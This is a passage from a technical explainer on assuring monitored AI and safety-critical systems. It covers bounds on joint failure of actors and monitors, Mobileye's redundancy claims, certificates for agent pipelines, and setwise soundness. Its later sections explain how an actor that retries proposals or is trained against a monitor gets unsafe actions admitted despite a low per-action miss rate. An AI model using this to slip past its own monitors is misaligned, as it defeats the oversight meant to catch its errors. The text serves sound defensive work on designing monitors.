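A single observed failure shows that B is imperfect, so p<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the limit is p<sub>A</sub>, the same as without B. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code and the language-model judges in Yang's study have all missed unsafe actions, so each has a probability of imperfection of 1. They may still prevent a lot of harm, but the limit doesn't reflect that.

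### Misses and false alarms in a monitored system

A reactor has a safe state that either protection system can bring about, but many aircraft systems have to keep working. Littlewood and Rushby therefore adapted the result to a design in which A is the actor and B is a monitor that raises an alarm so that another system can take over or compensate for the loss. Because the actor works continuously, they count its failures per hour instead of per demand.

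They also treat misses and false alarms separately, since a monitor could be perfect at detecting hazards and still raise false alarms. For misses, the formula is:

risk per hour from misses ≤ c<sub>1</sub> × (M<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B1</sub>)

Here F<sub>A</sub> is the actor's rate of unsafe failures, and P<sub>B1</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them. M<sub>1</sub> is the rate of undetected failures caused by anything the actor and monitor share, such as a sensor, and c<sub>1</sub> is the loss from a missed failure.

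Suppose the actor fails unsafely once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If they share nothing, undetected failures occur at most once in 10 million hours. If a shared sensor also causes one undetected failure per million hours, the maximum rate is 11 times higher. Even a monitor known to be perfect would lower that maximum rate by less than a tenth.

The formula for false alarms is similar:

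risk per hour from false alarms ≤ c<sub>2</sub> × (M<sub>2</sub> + F<sub>B2</sub> × P<sub>B2</sub>)

P<sub>B2</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, and F<sub>B2</sub> is how often such an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms. M<sub>2</sub> is the rate of false alarms from shared parts, and c<sub>2</sub> is the loss from each false alarm. Adding the two formulas gives a limit on the total risk.

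The second risk, a false alarm, exists only because designers added a monitor. If false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P<sub>B2</sub> may need to be as low as 1 in a million. Testing can relax this requirement to about 1 in 1,000 if it shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

An unnecessary intervention by a monitor can be dangerous, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The aircraft stalled repeatedly and rolled rapidly. A monitor treated any reported roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that the aircraft's data network had failed, so it triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

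The monitor had worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of a network failure, since the roll rates were real. A monitor can be perfect only at checking a stated property, so a tiny probability of imperfection is of little use if that property is the wrong one to check. How well a property indicates danger varies from one situation to another, so Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers should assess its quality separately, as a reliability.

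Attempts to prevent false alarms can also create a common cause of failure. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of the main computers counted as healthy even though its commands weren't reaching the pumps, so the alarm had no effect. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

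They argue that a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That check would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms. More generally, they recommend taking the monitored property directly from the system's safety case. Software often meets its detailed requirements even when the system is unsafe, so a monitor that checks the same requirements may add little.

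### When the assessor's doubts are linked

The derivation treats p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> as known, but an assessor can only estimate them. A reason to doubt one estimate may also be a reason to doubt the other. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make B more likely to have a fault too.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developers misunderstood the requirements:

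| | Requirements understood (90%) | Requirements misunderstood (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's failure probability | 0.00001 | 0.00091 | 0.0001 |
| Probability that B is imperfect | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.00000001 | 0.000083 | 0.0000083 |

The correct average of the product is about eight in a million, whereas multiplying the two averages gives one in a million, as before. The cause is again covariance, but the two quantities now vary together in the assessor's beliefs instead of from one demand to the next.

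Littlewood and Rushby argue that hard demands don't cause this link, because they affect how often A fails, whereas p<sub>B</sub> concerns whether B has any fault at all. They attribute it to problems that affect both channels, such as misunderstood requirements or shared equipment. Their solution is to set aside a probability C that such a problem exists and assume that the system then always fails:

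P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>

P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's average estimates if there is no such problem. With C at 1 in 100,000, P<sub>A</sub> at 1 in 1,000 and P<sub>B</sub> at 1 in 100, the limit is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing both P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> to 1 in 10,000 would make their product a thousand times smaller, but the limit would still be just above 1 in 100,000 because C would be unchanged.

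C is also the hardest number to justify, since assessors usually have little evidence about how their doubts are related. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) therefore gives a method that does not need C. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. If both claims are true, the system's failure probability is below 1 in 10 million. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most 10% (5% + 5%), however closely the doubts are related. So the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 10 million.

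This method doesn't show how unreliable the system might be in the remaining 10% of cases. From the same two claims, Littlewood and Povyakalo could show only that the average failure probability is at most about 1 in 20. This is because the two 5% doubts might coincide, and the claims don't rule out that A would then always fail and B would be imperfect.

An assessor who can rule out the most extreme values gets a much lower limit on the average. If A certainly fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and B certainly has no more than a 10% chance of being imperfect, the limit falls to about 5 in a million. A regulator who cares about average risk should therefore ask for these upper limits on A and B as well as the two confidence levels.

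### Monitors that are almost perfect

Passing every test is only weak evidence that a monitor is perfect. A monitor that passes a million tests might be perfect, or it might fail once in 100 million demands. If assessors can state only limited prior beliefs, then under the most pessimistic interpretation of those beliefs, their confidence in perfection may stay the same no matter how many tests the monitor passes.

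*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection". A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on each demand is below a limit ε, which assessors set low enough to make a failure unlikely during the system's life. For example, a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has about a 99% chance of never failing if its probability of failure on each demand is 1 in 10,000.

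If q<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − q<sub>B</sub>) + p<sub>A</sub> × q<sub>B</sub>

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect. The two channels can't fail together more often than B fails, and B fails with probability at most ε. The second term covers the case where B isn't quasi-perfect, and again assumes the worst, that B fails whenever A does.

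If ε is 1 in 10 million and the same two 95% claims are made about quasi-perfection instead of perfection, an assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1.99 in 10 million. This limit is about twice the one from perfection, but tests can support it better.

The tests still have to be very extensive. Zhao and colleagues give an illustration loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of 27 programs never failed. With ε set at one in a million, their upper limit for q<sub>B</sub> is about 78% after one test without a failure, still 74% after 100,000, and 0.014% after 10 million. Unless testers can run several times 1/ε demands, most of the confidence must therefore come from B's simplicity and from analysis of its design.

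### Monitors that must interpret images or language

Many AI systems need monitors that are too complex for a credible claim of perfection. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system "assuredly guarded" if its monitor uses no machine learning, either to perceive its surroundings or to choose a response, and "unassuredly guarded" if its monitor depends on machine learning. If engineers can also show that the monitor in an assuredly guarded system is possibly perfect, the earlier result supports a strong claim for the whole system.

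An unmanned aircraft that must stay within a fixed area can be in the first group, because a conventional navigation system determines its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it leaves the area. A self-driving car usually belongs in the second group. Engineers can verify a program that uses ordinary physics to check a planned path for collisions, but the program usually gets the positions of objects from a learned perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, even a perfect calculation will show a clear path. This failure belongs in M<sub>1</sub> in the formula for misses, so making the calculation more reliable won't reduce it.

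The fatal 2018 collision between an Uber self-driving car and a pedestrian in Arizona shows how perception can fail even when the sensors detect something. During the 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software classified the woman, who was walking with a bicycle, at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path.

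A monitor with its own learned perception would share less with the actor, but it would be another fallible channel. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image won't alter some neural networks' answers, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that such proofs have worked only for relatively simple networks. The proofs also show only that an answer is stable, and the monitor needs it to be correct. In their June 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby say that assuring learned perception is typically infeasible, though they cite early research on the problem. They also report progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but consider it well short of the understanding that assurance requires.

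The main proposed remedy is to keep a conventionally engineered backup as the last line of defence. In a car, this could be a simple radar system that brakes when something is in the way. Its coverage is limited, since forward collisions are only one kind of accident and braking isn't always the right response. It might also brake too often for passengers to tolerate.

A learned safety layer can make these interventions rarer. If the car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the backup would brake hard at the last moment. A safety layer that detects only an unidentified obstacle could change lanes earlier. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system is designed to keep the reactor within safe limits before it needs an emergency shutdown. The safety case relies on the backup for protection and on the learned layer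 only to keep the backup's interventions tolerably rare, so the evidence for the learned layer can be much weaker.

Giving the layers different sensors or perception software should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish that the layers' failures are independent. They also suggest a perception system that continually predicts what its sensors should detect next and checks more closely when the error is large. For example, if a car it has been tracking suddenly disappears, the system might infer that an undetected truck is blocking the view.

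Designers can also make the monitor's task easier. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing driving into narrow situations, called micro-ODDs (operational design domains), each with its own simple backup. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway backup could look further ahead and reduce speed. The vehicle must then reliably recognise its current situation, and they think this may be simple enough to do without machine learning. A more drastic option is to change the system's surroundings. For example, a shuttle bus on an isolated track doesn't need a learned system to recognise other road users.

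For language models, the most promising remedy is to have the model produce something that a conventional program can check. If a model writes a plan or a piece of software, a verification tool can test it against stated requirements. If the output fails, the tool's error report can help the model try again. The checker doesn't need to interpret the model's reasoning, so it may be simple enough to claim that it is possibly perfect. But this works only if somebody has stated the requirements precisely and a reliable tool exists for that kind of output. A tool for testing aircraft designs, for instance, might not be able to analyse an unusual asymmetrical one.

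Many requests to a general-purpose model have no such test. A monitor checking a request to rewrite an essay may be unable to distinguish a user improving their own English from one disguising plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules about acceptable behaviour can provide only weak assurance here, because applying them requires an accurate understanding of the situation.

A single AI agent may need both kinds of monitor. If it issues refunds, a few lines of code can check each payment against a fixed limit, and engineers could reasonably claim that those lines are perfect. A learned monitor would have to judge whether the customer's complaint justifies the refund, because that requires interpreting language. The simple check would limit the loss from each payment, but estimating how many unjustified refunds below the limit still get through would require measuring the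 learned monitor on the agent's own errors.

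## Limits on joint failure when dependence is unknown

Once testers have seen both layers fail, neither can be perfect, and nobody can say in advance how often they will fail together. Engineers can still put an upper limit on the joint failure rate, but how low they can set it depends on what they assume or can measure about the dependence between the layers' failures.

### What two failure rates show on their own

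Suppose two layers fail on shares p and q of the same demands. With no other information, the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the possible range:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit holds because the layers can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. The lower limit is above zero only if p and q add up to more than 1, because then both layers must fail on some of the same demands.

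If one monitor misses 10% of unsafe actions and another misses 5%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. It would be 0.5% if they failed independently. The worst case occurs if the weaker monitor misses everything that the stronger one misses, and the two rates alone don't rule this out. An engineer can therefore claim only that the pair misses at most 5%, which the stronger monitor achieves alone. Adding a third monitor that misses 8% wouldn't lower this bound.

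A majority vote of monitors can do worse than a single monitor. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of unsafe actions, and whenever one misses, exactly one other does too. The majority vote then misses 15%.

If testers have measured a monitor's miss rate only on unsafe actions from sources other than the actor it checks, the only guaranteed upper limit on the joint failure rate is the actor's own error rate, the same limit as with no monitor.

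### Assuming a limit on the dependence

Engineers who want credit for a second layer have to rule out the worst case somehow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, did this by assumption. They call two kinds of failure "one side c-approximate independent" if:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The number c is an upper limit on the coincident-failure ratio ρ. Setting c to 1 means the monitor and the system fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a larger c allows them to fail together more often than that.

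Suppose a car has two sensing channels, either of which can prevent an accident, and they may fail together on no more than one demand in 100 million. If both channels are equally reliable, each can fail with probability √(0.00000001/c). The last column uses the rule that claiming a rate below p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p demands without a failure:

| Assumed limit on ρ | Allowed failure rate of each channel | Test demands for each channel |
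|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| c = 10 | 1 in 32,000 | 95,000 |
| c = 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| No limit | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A tenfold increase in c requires only about three times as much testing, so even a loose limit on dependence would be extremely valuable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own design has three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They count two kinds of mistake, missing a real danger and reacting to one that isn't there, which they call a ghost. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, the majority makes a mistake of either kind with probability at most 6cp². They calculated that checking the design against their target of one such mistake in a billion hours would take on the order of 100,000 examples for each subsystem, instead of a billion for the whole system.

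They didn't measure c, but infer that it is small from how the sensors work. Bad weather impairs a camera but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to affect a camera. Fog, rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But they argue that a camera in fog tends to miss objects, whereas lidar tends to report objects that aren't there because its light reflects off particles in the air. Missed objects and false detections are counted separately, so these errors don't coincide.

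The argument covers the causes of error that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought of, but not demands that are hard for every sensor, such as a child hidden behind a parked van until the last moment. The company's arithmetic works for any c that engineers can justify, although justifying one is difficult. An article on MacSurfer went too far in objecting that the arithmetic doesn't work unless the sensors' errors are completely uncorrelated.

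### Why c is hard to verify

To confirm that c is at most 10 in the example, testers would have to show that one channel fails on no more than about 1 in 3,200 of the other's failures. They would need to observe about 9,500 failures of the other channel, with the first channel failing on none of them. Because the other channel fails only once in 32,000 demands, this would take about 300 million demands, as many as testing the whole system directly would take.

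Testers could save time by concentrating on hard conditions such as fog, but only if somebody has thought to include the conditions that matter.

They could also measure ρ on early versions of the channels, which fail more often, and assume it stays the same as the channels improve. But a rare shared cause can be hard to detect at that stage. Suppose such a cause disables both channels on 1 demand in 10 million. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, independent failures would coincide on 1 demand in a million, and the shared cause raises ρ only to about 1.1. If developers then improve each channel to 1 failure in 32,000 demands without removing the shared cause, ρ rises to about 100. Joint failures would be ten times as common as the target allows, even though a c of 10 had seemed generous in the early tests.

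### What Mobileye has claimed since

Shashua is the chief executive of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The company now uses two channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), each channel builds its own complete model of the car's surroundings, and the company tested each with a separate fleet of cars. Shashua compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

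Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, an undated description of the design, says that each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of testing, while a system that combines all the sensor data into one model would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. These figures are roughly consistent with multiplying the channels' hourly failure probabilities. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, the product is one in 100 million.

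In its account of its safety methodology, Mobileye says that separating the sensors increases independence "in the sense that" the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities. This claim is stronger than the 2017 paper's because it amounts to setting c to 1. None of these three descriptions reports a measured value of c.

Separate fleets couldn't have measured how often both channels make the same mistake, because cars on different roads never face the same demand. Mobileye later put both channels in a single prototype, which it said was "believed to deliver a higher mean time between failures". Such a car could record shared mistakes, at least those common enough to count.

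Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a long average time between failures is critical but not sufficient, and that a car must also avoid unreasonable risks. They point out that human accident statistics include illegal and careless driving, and that people judge drivers by whether they avoid reckless behaviour. Their article gives no value of c either.

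### A certificate from measured overlaps

Engineers can avoid assuming a value of c if they measure some of the overlap and assume the worst about the rest. Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a method of this kind for pipelines of AI agents in which every stage must succeed. It gives a lower bound on the pipeline's success rate, with a stated level of confidence.

Without data on how often stages fail on the same tasks, the guaranteed minimum success rate for a pipeline is often too low to be useful. If each of four stages succeeds on 75% of tasks, each could fail on a different quarter, and no task would get through all four. The guaranteed minimum is therefore zero, whereas multiplying the four success rates, which assumes independence, gives 32%.

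The method has three steps:

1. Testers run the stages on the same tasks. They count how often each stage succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, if possible, how often each group of three does.
2. They put confidence limits on each of these frequencies, wide enough that all the limits hold at once with 95% confidence.
3. A computer considers every possible pattern of success and failure, of which there are 16 for four stages. It looks for the probabilities of these patterns that make success at every stage as rare as possible, while keeping every measured frequency within its limits.

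The last step finds the floor by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly. The method requires no assumption about why stages fail together, but the tasks must be independent draws from the mix the pipeline will face in use.

Suppose each of three stages succeeds on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The tasks on which stages 1 and 2 both succeed and those on which stages 1 and 3 both succeed all fall within the 60% on which stage 1 succeeds. These two sets must therefore overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of tasks, and all three stages succeed on that overlap. If only the three separate success rates were known, the lower bound would be zero.

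Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four agents that ran on the same model and attempted 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. The frequencies for single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.55% on that rate, and adding the frequencies for the four groups of three raised it to 41.16%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of tasks, since the bound would have been 52.7% if the measured frequencies had been exact.

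The agents came from a design that needs only three of the four to succeed, but 0.4116 is a lower bound on how often all four succeed. All four had attempted the same tasks, so testers could have counted the tasks on which they all succeeded, which would give a lower bound of about 0.50. The certificate is useful when nobody has run the complete pipeline and testers have only seen smaller groups of stages work together.

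Measuring more groups doesn't always raise the floor. All the confidence limits share the 5% chance of error, so each additional frequency widens them all. Testers can prevent this from lowering the floor by setting the widths in advance for the largest set of frequencies they might use. In the four-agent test, this precaution reduced the pairwise floor by only about 0.01. A more serious obstacle is the number of patterns, which doubles with every stage and makes a fifty-stage pipeline infeasible to analyze.

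### How a fitted model can mislead

The usual alternative is to estimate the missing overlaps with a statistical model. For example, engineers might assume that one hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the task, makes all the stages more or less likely to succeed, and that this factor follows a bell curve. They fit the model to how often each stage and each pair of stages succeeds, then calculate how often all the stages should succeed together.

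For the three stages above, a model of this type gives 39.2%. The worst case gives 33.0% with the same single-stage and pairwise frequencies. If the worst case holds, the model is 6.2 percentage points too optimistic, and testing the stages singly or in pairs cannot reveal the error.

More data make the problem worse. Engineers normally report a lower confidence limit instead of the model's best estimate. With few tasks, this limit may be far enough below the 39.2% estimate to be below the true 33.0% as well. The gap between the estimate and the limit roughly halves each time the number of tasks quadruples, but the estimate's 6.2-point error stays the same, so the whole confidence interval eventually lies above the true value.

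Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this case 200 times at each of several sample sizes. The 95% limit should have been at or below the true success rate in about 190 of the 200 simulations at each size, but it was that low in 72 simulations with 250 tasks and in only 2 with 2,000 tasks. When the simulated data came from the assumed model, the limit held 94% to 96% of the time at every sample size. The floor from the linear program held in all 1,600 simulations.

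Bhardwaj and colleagues corrected an earlier version of this experiment, which drew its data from the assumed model and so couldn't have shown the effect. The new version uses the least favourable case that the pairwise data allow. It proves that a fitted model can fail in this way, but not that models of real agents usually do. Counting how often all three stages succeed together would reveal the error, but it would also make the model unnecessary.

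### Pipelines and monitored systems err in opposite directions

Dependence helps a pipeline, as it did in the two-agent handoff, but harms a monitored system, which fails only if the actor and the monitor both fail. The table shows two components that each fail on 10% of demands:

| How the failures coincide | Both fail | Pipeline fails | Monitored system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 20% | 0% |
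| As independence predicts | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| More often than independence predicts | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, assuming independence gives the pipeline a failure rate of 19% when the true rate is 15%, an error in the safe direction. For the monitored system, the same assumption gives 1% when the true rate is 5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues at one point describe the figure from multiplication as wrong in the unsafe direction, which is true of redundant designs but not of the pipelines that their certificate covers.

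The linear program's worst case spreads failures across as many tasks as possible, which is the best case for a monitored system. The floor of 0.4116 therefore does not limit how often a monitor misses its actor's errors.

Engineers could adapt the method by using the program to find the highest possible rate of joint failure. This adds nothing with only two layers, because the answer is the rate at which both fail, which testers have to measure, but it can help with more. If three monitors each miss 10% of unsafe actions and each pair jointly misses 1%, all three jointly miss at most 1%. Without the pairwise data, the limit would be 10%.

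### Putting a probability on the dependence

Assessors who can't measure joint failures may still have reasons to think that two channels don't share many weaknesses. Littlewood and Povyakalo wanted to turn such a belief into a defensible limit on joint failure. They had talked to engineers who were licensing a protection system with two software channels. The system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a million. The engineers claimed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the channels and multiplied them to get one in a million. They accepted that the channels might be somewhat dependent, but thought their claims for each channel were cautious enough to make up for it.

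Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that this offsets optimism about one quantity with caution about another without checking that the two balance. In their method, the assessor states a doubt D, the probability that the channels' failures are worse than independent (ρ greater than 1). The method doesn't use the probability that ρ equals exactly 1, because independence is a single point in a continuous range and nobody could reasonably be 90% sure of it.

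If ρ is at most 1, the system fails no more often than the product of the two rates. If ρ is greater than 1, the method assumes the Fréchet worst case, so the system is only as good as its better channel:

P(system fails) ≤ (1 − D) × p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub> + D × min(p<sub>A</sub>, p<sub>B</sub>)

The limit for the engineers' system is about 11 in a million with a 10% doubt and 2 in a million with a 1% doubt. The product of their two claims was already equal to the target of one in a million, so any doubt puts the limit above the target, and no amount of successful testing can bring it back down. To meet the target despite some doubt, the engineers would have to support stronger claims about the channels.

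Testing the whole system can reduce the doubt, D. Suppose each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and D is 10%, which gives an initial limit of about 1 in 10,000. If the channels always failed together, the system would have only about a 14% chance of handling 2,000 demands without a failure, so 2,000 demands without a failure are evidence against such strong dependence. They reduce D to 3.7% and the limit to about 1 in 48,000.

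The tests also change the most pessimistic belief consistent with the assessor's statements, from the channels always failing together to the system failing on about 1 demand in 1,850. That rate is high enough to matter but low enough that 2,000 test demands could have produced no failures.

The amount of testing needed for a target of one in a million depends heavily on the doubt D. If the channels fail on 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands, a 10% doubt requires 43,667 demands without a failure, but a 1% doubt requires only 1,055. If both channels fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, 100,000 successful tests would be enough even for a 23% doubt. For comparison, the developers of a proposed British reactor planned 50,000 tests of its control systems.

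These results set an upper limit on the mean of the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate, so the system's actual failure rate could still be higher. They also assume that each channel's failure rate is known, although Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest substituting cautious estimates.

### Where the doubt could come from

D is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and Povyakalo's only experimental evidence for it came from Knight and Leveson's programs. For 139 of 162 pairs, a statistical test didn't reject the hypothesis that their failures were no worse than independent. The other 23 pairs suggest a doubt of about 14%. But the test could also have failed to reject it because a pair's programs failed too rarely, so 14% may be too low.

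For language models, the evidence supports much more doubt about independence. All six pairs of judges in Yang's main test missed the same actions at least three times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. An assessor of a similar pair should put D close to 100% and so give the second judge almost no credit.

The same reasoning works with a limit on ρ above 1. The assessor can let D be the probability that ρ exceeds some value c, and replace the product in the formula with c × p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of unsafe actions, and the assessor is 90% sure that ρ is at most 5. The joint miss rate is then at most 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 5.5%. This is far above the 1% expected under independence, but only a little over half of either judge's own miss rate.

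Records from systems in use would give assessors a firmer basis for D or c. Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no published data on how often the channels of real safety systems fail together, even though several such systems had been running for a long time. They recommend recording every time one channel fails and the other doesn't, even when the system as a whole works. This isn't always possible, because a protection system may never use its second channel once the first has shut the plant down. A stack of monitors for an AI agent loses the same data if it stops checking at the first rejection. Operators could collect this data by running every monitor on every action and logging all the verdicts, which would take some extra computation.

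## Safety guarantees that hold whatever the actor proposes

Engineers who rely on a measured or assumed ρ have to revisit it whenever the actor changes. A guarantee that doesn't refer to the actor would avoid this. The classic Simplex design has one, but only if its monitor never errs. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), works out what a fallible monitor would need to support the same kind of guarantee. A low miss rate on each action is not enough, because an actor can respond to a rejection by proposing something else.

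### How retries defeat a low miss rate

Suppose a monitor admits 5% of unsafe actions, and every action available to the actor is currently unsafe. The actor proposes one action after another until the monitor admits one. If the monitor's errors on different actions are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of *k* proposals is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>, which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50.

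This can happen even if the actor isn't malicious. Many planners generate several candidates and use the first one that passes, and some gates for AI agents explain each rejection so that the agent can try again.

The result depends on how the monitor's errors on different actions coincide:

| Errors on different actions | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always occur together | 5% | 5% | 5% |
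| Are independent | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Never occur together | 5% | 50% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits for any form of dependence. In general, if the monitor wrongly admits each unsafe action with probability α, the chance of admitting at least one of *k* lies between α and the smaller of *k*α and 1. Dependence between two monitors makes them less useful, but dependence between one monitor's errors on successive proposals helps, because an actor that has failed once will probably keep failing.

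A monitor can be vulnerable to retries even if it always gives the same verdict on the same action. Suppose a set of fixed rules misses 5% of all possible unsafe commands. Resubmitting a rejected command gains nothing, but an actor that picks a new unsafe command at random each time has a 40% chance of getting one through in ten tries. Training an actor against a monitor is a similar search with far more tries.

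Repeated tries are rarely independent in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that one Llama model solves an average mathematics problem on 27% of tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Iyengar measured correct answers rather than a monitor's misses, but the same pattern could arise with a monitor that is nearly impossible to fool in some situations and easy to fool in others. Retries would then do less harm on average than independence predicts, and most of the harm would occur where the monitor is weak.

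*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one action several times from checking several actions, which has the opposite effect. If a monitor's errors are independent across checks of the same action, taking the majority of three checks reduces a 5% miss rate to 0.7%. But repeated checks by language models are far from independent. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

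Retries also make an approval less trustworthy. Suppose an actor can solve half of its tasks, getting these right on 90% of tries, and never gets the other half right. The monitor admits every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. An answer admitted on the first try has about a 6% chance of being wrong. An answer admitted only on the third try has an 85% chance, because two rejections are strong evidence that the actor can't solve the task. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematical reasoning, too, answers that passed only after many attempts were more often wrong.

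Designers may do best to allow the actor very few attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models rewrite programs until the programs passed a set of tests. When the study penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

A simple defence is to fix the number of tries in advance and make each test stricter. With ten tries and a miss rate of 0.5% on each, the chance of admitting an unsafe action is at most 5%, regardless of how the errors are correlated. The monitor has to count every try, including any the agent makes after restarting the task.

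### Testing the whole admitted set

A more general solution is to control errors in the set of all actions the monitor would admit at a given moment, whether or not the actor proposes them. The monitor has setwise soundness at level α if this set contains an unsafe action with probability at most α. An action counts as safe here only if it breaks no safety rule and leaves the fallback able to recover.

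Suppose a drone has three possible routes, each with its own wind sensor, and the wind is too strong on all of them. The monitor tests each route separately and wrongly admits it 5% of the time. Over 100 such occasions, its errors might fall like this:

| Routes the monitor would admit | Occasions |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| C only | 5 |
| A and B | 1 |

The monitor wrongly admits each of the three routes on 5 of 100 occasions, and it admits at least one unsafe route on 14. An actor that only proposes route A gets an unsafe route approved on 5 occasions. Trying all three routes raises this to 14, which is the maximum for any actor because the monitor admits no unsafe route on the other 86.

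To limit setwise failures to 5%, engineers can tighten each route's test until it admits an unsafe route only 1.7% of the time. The table compares the two designs. The last row assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve and that the wind on a safe route is three standard errors below the limit.

| | Separate tests at 5% | Whole set limited to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe route admitted when the actor proposes only A | 5% | 1.7% |
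| Unsafe route admitted when the actor tries all three | 14% | At most 5% |
| Safe route rejected | 9% | 19% |

Limiting errors for the whole set roughly doubles the false alarms in this example, and the cost would rise with more routes.

Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of a setwise failure equals the highest probability with which any actor can get an unsafe action admitted.

Setwise soundness is sufficient because an unsafe proposal can go ahead only if it is in the admitted set, and a setwise failure occurs whenever that set contains an unsafe action. So no actor can get unsafe actions admitted more often than setwise failures occur.

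A 5% limit on how often the monitor admits an unsafe action can hold for every actor only if setwise failures, in which the admitted set contains an unsafe action, occur at most 5% of the time. An actor with access to the true state of the system and the full admitted set can propose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. If setwise failures occur more than 5% of the time, this actor will exceed the limit.

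Few real actors know this much, and a monitor without setwise soundness might still be adequate against an actor that proposes a single action and never retries. But the imaginary actor isn't always much more dangerous than an ordinary one. In the drone example, an actor that tries every route does as well as the imaginary one.

Engineers don't need to know ρ to use this result, but they also can't use the actor's reliability to tighten the guarantee. Suppose the actor errs on 1 demand in 100 and setwise failures occur on 1 in 10,000. The guaranteed limit on admitted unsafe actions is 1 in 10,000, because the actor might err on every demand where the admitted set is unsound. To claim 1 in a million, the product of the two rates, engineers would have to measure the dependence or make an assumption about it.

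### Three further conditions for a safe system

Setwise soundness limits how often the monitor admits unsafe actions, but the system as a whole can still fail in other ways.

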